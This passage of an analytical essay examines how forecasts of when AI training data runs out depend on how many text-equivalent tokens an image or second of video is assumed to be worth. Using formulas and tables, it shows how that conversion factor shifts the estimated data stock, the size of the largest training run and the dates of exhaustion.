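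Counting ten passes over the data as ten times as much data is harder to justify. Villalobos and colleagues had cited estimates that repetition could multiply the effective amount of text by at most 3 to 15, and lowered the upper limit to 5 because reaching 15 would take an impractical number of passes. Khandelwal and colleagues later fitted a law in which repetition multiplies the effective amount of image data by at most 2, regardless of the number of passes. With a multiplier of 5 for text and 2 for images and video, the example comes to 7.2 quadrillion tokens.

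Epoch presents the example as an illustration and acknowledges that its conversion factors are weak. It calls the range of 2 to 290 "an extremely rough guess" and sees "significant room for disagreement". It also warns that multimodal data may do little to improve reasoning, and says there was too little research on transfer between media to show whether images and video would help with language.

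The exchange rates that researchers have since measured on plain text are mostly near zero or negative, so neither 22 nor 30 text tokens per image is a good estimate of how much ordinary text an image can replace when training a model for language. The factors may be more reasonable for a developer who also wants a model to understand pictures, but Epoch didn't derive them from tests of that kind.

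### Forecasts and datasets since 2024

*AI in 2030*, a report commissioned by Google DeepMind, describes the right way to compare other media with text as "unclear". It suggests that, under assumptions based on existing tokenizers, multimodal data might increase the public data stock tenfold or more.

The report doesn't show how it reached that factor, but Epoch's earlier stock estimates imply roughly how many tokens each image or second of video would have to add. Increasing 500 trillion tokens of text tenfold requires another 4,500 trillion. Divided among 20 trillion images and seconds of video, that is 225 tokens each. This is close to the 256 tokens of MAGVIT-v2 and about ten times Epoch's earlier central value.

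Epoch's change from an estimate that doubles the stock to one that multiplies it by 10 could therefore come entirely from the choice of tokenizer, without Epoch having found more data or new evidence that images are useful.

The report adds that multimodal data would support further growth only if training on it improved valuable capabilities to a similar degree. Epoch expected developers to use much more of this data in the near term but was unsure whether they would continue. A shorter summary, Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?*, argues that public text would last until at least 2027 and that developers could generate large amounts of synthetic data. Its answer to the data problem does not include multimodal data.

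Some widely used sources still avoid conversion. Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2026), which uses Epoch's figures, explains that there is "no universal unit" for dataset size. The unit may be tokens for text models, pictures for image models and clips for video models. The 2022 paper similarly kept words and images separate. Data Stewards' *AI Summer, Data Winter*, a commentary on Stanford University's AI Index 2026, reports that the Index cites projections of data exhaustion between 2026 and 2032, the dates that Villalobos and colleagues gave for text alone.

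A forecaster can also assign a different factor to each stream of data. *The Robot Data Factory* (2026) does this for the recordings of a robot with cameras, a laser scanner (LiDAR) and other sensors. It divides the uncompressed bytes in each stream by a number of bytes per token and adds up the results. The average number of bytes per token for the whole robot is

$$\varphi_{\text{eff}} = \left(\frac{w_v}{\varphi_v} + \frac{w_{pc}}{\varphi_{pc}} + \frac{w_{nv}}{\varphi_{nv}}\right)^{-1}$$

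where each $w$ is a stream's share of the bytes and each $\varphi$ is its number of bytes per token. The subscripts stand for video, the laser scanner's point cloud and other non-video data.

The reference robot produces 1,306 megabytes of video and 14 megabytes of non-video sensor data per second. The paper assumes 40 bytes per token for the non-video data. Its results imply about 3,100 bytes per token for video when each patch covers a single frame, and about 12,600 when each patch spans several frames. The non-video sensors therefore supply 1% of the bytes but 45% of the tokens in the first case and 76% in the second.

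The paper reports raw token counts and doesn't convert them into text equivalents. A reader who took these counts as a measure of content would conclude that the sensors became more important when the video tokenizer changed, even though the robot recorded the same data.

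## How much the choice of factor changes a forecast

Epoch AI uses a range of 2 to 290 text tokens per image or second of video. Across that range, the estimated data stock varies about twelvefold. The date when the data runs out moves by only two or three years, but the size of the largest possible training run changes by a factor of more than 100.

### From tokens to training compute

Epoch AI converts a data stock into a training run with the formula $C = 6ND$ and the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. That ratio makes $N = D/20$, so

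$$C = 6 \times \frac{D}{20} \times D = 0.3D^2$$

Doubling the data quadruples the compute because the model doubles in size too. The table starts with 500 trillion tokens of text and adds 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video at $k$ tokens each. For $k$, 2 and 290 are the ends of Epoch's range, 22 is its central guess, and 1,024 is Chameleon's count. The last two columns show how much longer the combined stock lasts than text alone, at two rates of growth in dataset size.

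| $k$ | Total (trillion tokens) | Largest run (FLOP), 20 tokens per parameter | Largest run (FLOP), 400 tokens per parameter | Delay at 2.4× a year | Delay at 3.7× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| text only | 500 | 7.5 × 10²⁸ | 3.8 × 10²⁷ | – | – |
| 2 | 540 | 8.7 × 10²⁸ | 4.4 × 10²⁷ | 0.1 years | 0.1 years |
| 22 | 940 | 2.7 × 10²⁹ | 1.3 × 10²⁸ | 0.7 years | 0.5 years |
| 290 | 6,300 | 1.2 × 10³¹ | 6.0 × 10²⁹ | 2.9 years | 1.9 years |
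| 1,024 | 20,980 | 1.3 × 10³² | 6.6 × 10³⁰ | 4.3 years | 2.9 years |

Raising $k$ from 2 to 290 multiplies the largest run by 136. The text estimate matters less: with $k$ fixed at 22, the largest run changes by a factor of about 20 across the 95% range that Villalobos and colleagues give for the indexed web (130 to 2,100 trillion tokens).

The column for 400 tokens per parameter is closer to recent practice. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that developers have trained recent models on 20 times as much data per parameter as the Chinchilla ratio. At 400 tokens per parameter, the formula becomes $C = 0.015D^2$, so a developer uses up the same data with a twentieth of the compute needed at the Chinchilla ratio.

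These figures aren't hard limits, because a developer who runs out of data can still train a bigger model on the same tokens. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that progress could continue this way, at a slowing pace, for another three to six years, which is longer than the delay from raising $k$ from 2 to 290.

Electricity may limit training runs before data does. Epoch AI expected it to cap them at around 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030. With today's stock, data is the tighter limit if $k$ is below about 16. But if the whole stock grows by half by 2030, as Epoch projects for text, even $k$ = 2 allows a run of that size. The difference between 290 and 1,024 would then have no practical effect, because electricity would limit training well before data did.

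### Why dates move less

Developers' use of data grows exponentially, so each extra year uses up a multiple of the previous year's amount. If the stock rises from $D_0$ to $D_1$, the delay in years is

$$\text{delay} = \frac{\log_{10}(D_1/D_0)}{g}$$

where $g$ is the growth in dataset size, in powers of ten per year. Villalobos and colleagues estimated $g$ at 0.38, or 2.4-fold growth a year. Going from $k$ = 2 to $k$ = 290 multiplies the stock by 11.7, so the delay is 1.07/0.38 = 2.8 years. Across their 95% range for $g$, 0.27 to 0.48, it is between 4.0 and 2.2 years.

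A newer estimate from Epoch AI, which covers models listed up to August 2025, puts growth at 3.7-fold a year and so shortens the delay to 1.9 years. On that list, Alibaba's Qwen3 used 36 trillion tokens in April 2025. From that point, 500 trillion tokens of text would last until spring 2028 at the slower rate or spring 2027 at the faster one. With $k$ = 290, the dates become early 2031 and spring 2029.

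The faster rate doesn't fit well with a constant 20 tokens per parameter. Under $C = 0.3D^2$, 3.7 times as much data requires almost 14 times as much compute, but Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute has grown only about fivefold a year since 2020. Developers must have been raising the number of tokens per parameter, and Epoch AI found that this ratio had grown 3.1-fold a year in open-weight models since 2022. The trends cover different models and periods, so they need not match exactly.

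Slower growth in compute would make the conversion factor matter more. Epoch AI expects training runs to reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027, which would remove one source of growth. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that the computing power of newly sold AI chips grows about 2.5-fold a year. If training compute grew at that rate and the number of tokens per parameter stayed constant, raising $k$ from 2 to 290 would delay exhaustion by 5.4 years.

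### Tokens processed and text equivalents

The $D$ in $C = 6ND$ is the number of tokens the model processes. *More Than Seeing*, for example, counts image patches in $D$ along with text. Text-equivalent tokens measure something else, so using them as $D$ usually understates the compute.

An image worth 22 text tokens might take up 256 positions in the model's sequence. Wu and colleagues allowed as many as 1,536 when they tested their models. To keep the two numbers separate, let $T$ be the number of text tokens, $M$ the number of images and seconds of video, and $p$ the number of positions that each one takes up. If text-equivalent tokens determine the size of the model, then

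$$C = 0.3\,(T + kM)(T + pM)$$

This equals $0.3D^2$ only when $p = k$. With $k$ = 22 and $p$ = 256, training on the full stock takes 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP, six times the figure in the table.

The error also affects how much data a developer can train on. With 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP and all 500 trillion tokens of text, the developer could add 14 trillion images and seconds of video according to the simple formula, but only 2.7 trillion if each takes up 256 positions.

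Using raw token counts throughout would give the right compute for a model of a given size. But using them to choose that size would assume that a visual token is equal to a text token, and in some experiments, including those of Tong and colleagues, the best ratio of tokens to parameters differs between media.

### Supply and demand in different units

Forecasters estimate when training data will run out by comparing the stock of data with the amount developers use, so both need the same unit. Forecasters convert the stock into text equivalents, but developers usually report raw tokens. Epoch AI's list of training datasets includes 30 trillion tokens for Llama 4, a multimodal model, alongside totals for text-only models. Its figure for CLIP, 400 million, is the number of image-caption pairs. Our World in Data warns that readers can directly compare only systems in the same domain.

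Suppose a developer has 20 trillion tokens of text and adds 20 billion images at 1,024 tokens each. The reported total doubles to about 40 trillion. If each image counted as 22 text-equivalent tokens instead, the total would be only 20.4 trillion. A forecaster who compared the reported total with the stock of available data measured in text equivalents would set the date when that stock runs out about nine months too early.

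### Overlap, filtering and repetition

The next table changes the assumptions behind the central estimate of 940 trillion tokens, using $C = 0.3D^2$ throughout.

| Assumption | Calculation (trillion tokens) | Total | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's central factor | 500 + 440 | 940 | 2.7 × 10²⁹ |
| Add transcripts of all video, 3.1 tokens per second | 940 + 31 | 971 | 2.8 × 10²⁹ |
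| Add soundtracks, 94 tokens per second | 940 + 940 | 1,880 | 1.1 × 10³⁰ |
| Repeating visual data is worth 2 fresh passes instead of 5 | 500 + 440 × 0.2 × 2 | 676 | 1.4 × 10²⁹ |
| The same, but filtering keeps 8% of visual data instead of 20% | 500 + 440 × 0.08 × 2 | 570 | 9.8 × 10²⁸ |

The words in a filmed interview are part of its sound, and they may also be in the text stock if someone has posted a transcript. To avoid double counting, a forecaster would add only what the sound conveys beyond the words, and then only what the pictures convey beyond both. Nobody has measured those amounts for online video as a whole.

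Counting transcripts twice barely changes the forecast, even if every video has nonstop speech. Epoch AI leaves out soundtracks, and adding them at the codec rate would double the total and quadruple the compute. If developers transcribe podcasts to get more text, a forecaster also has to avoid counting the same words again as audio.

For text, Epoch AI assumed that only a fifth of the stock is of high enough quality to be useful and that developers train on that fifth five times. The two adjustments cancel out in its median estimate, leaving 500 trillion tokens.

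They may not cancel for other media. Khandelwal and colleagues estimate that five passes over the same images are worth only about two passes over new images, though they use the compute of five.

How much data filtering removes is even less certain. The 8% in the table is an upper bound on the share of its raw video that NVIDIA kept to pretrain the first Cosmos models, and a developer with other aims might keep more.

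### Whether visual data can replace text

Adding the stocks together assumes that a model can learn from images what it would have learned from text. For predicting ordinary text, the measured exchange rates are mostly near zero or negative, so the relevant total is close to the 500 trillion tokens of text, whatever tokenizer the developer uses. For a skill such as reading charts, images are worth much more, and ordinary prose may not fully replace them in any amount.

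A large conversion factor also implies an unusual training mix. At $k$ = 290, images and video make up 92% of the total stock. Epoch AI reported that multimodal models in 2024 used 10% to 40% image data, and that this share would have to be much larger for the stock to grow significantly.

If developers kept visual data to 40% of the mix, counted in text equivalents, they would run out of text when the total reached 833 trillion tokens. That total would include 333 trillion tokens of visual data, which the stock can supply at any factor of 17 or more. All these factors would therefore give the same date, about seven months later than with text alone at the slower growth rate.

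A mix dominated by images would also leave less of the model for text. Under the law of Khandelwal and colleagues, a model trained on only 10% text performs on text as if it had about 66% of its parameters. In three new training runs, the law predicted eight of nine losses to within 2.6%. The exception was the text loss in a run with 20% text, so the law is least reliable for the kind of mix that a high conversion factor implies.

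Tong and colleagues are more optimistic and describe unlabelled video as a large, mostly unused resource, but their experiments didn't show that it can substitute for text.

### One total or several

The best argument for a single total is that it gives a quick bound. A forecaster can choose a generous factor, such as 290 tokens per image, and see whether data still runs out within a few years. If it does, the exact factor hardly matters. Villalobos and colleagues used their total this way when they concluded that images and video would not prevent a bottleneck. A single total also lets readers compare forecasts, if each gives its factor, and compare data with other limits on training, such as power and chips.

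But the same total can hide which kind of data is scarce. In separate units, the stock is about 500 trillion tokens of text, 10 trillion images and 2.8 billion hours of video. The text is 14 times what Alibaba used for Qwen3. The images are about 10,000 times the nearly one billion that NVIDIA used for Cosmos 3, and the video is about 140 times NVIDIA's original 20 million hours. These comparisons show, without a conversion factor, that developers are much closer to using up the text.

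With separate totals, forecasters can also estimate what the data is good for. Villalobos and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of data should depend on the skills a developer wants. A forecast for coding could start with text and code and add video only if experiments showed it helped. A forecast for a household robot would need a separate estimate of useful footage, and much of the web's text might be irrelevant.

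This approach would require a growth rate for each medium and an exchange rate for each skill, and many of these haven't been measured yet. Khandelwal and colleagues warn that their coefficients probably depend on the tokenizers, model design and data quality, so a table of exchange rates for 20 skills could look far more precise than it is.

Separate stocks are still the better starting point because they can be added up later but can't be recovered from a single total. A forecast that does use a single total should also show the text-only result and calculate compute from the tokens the model would process.
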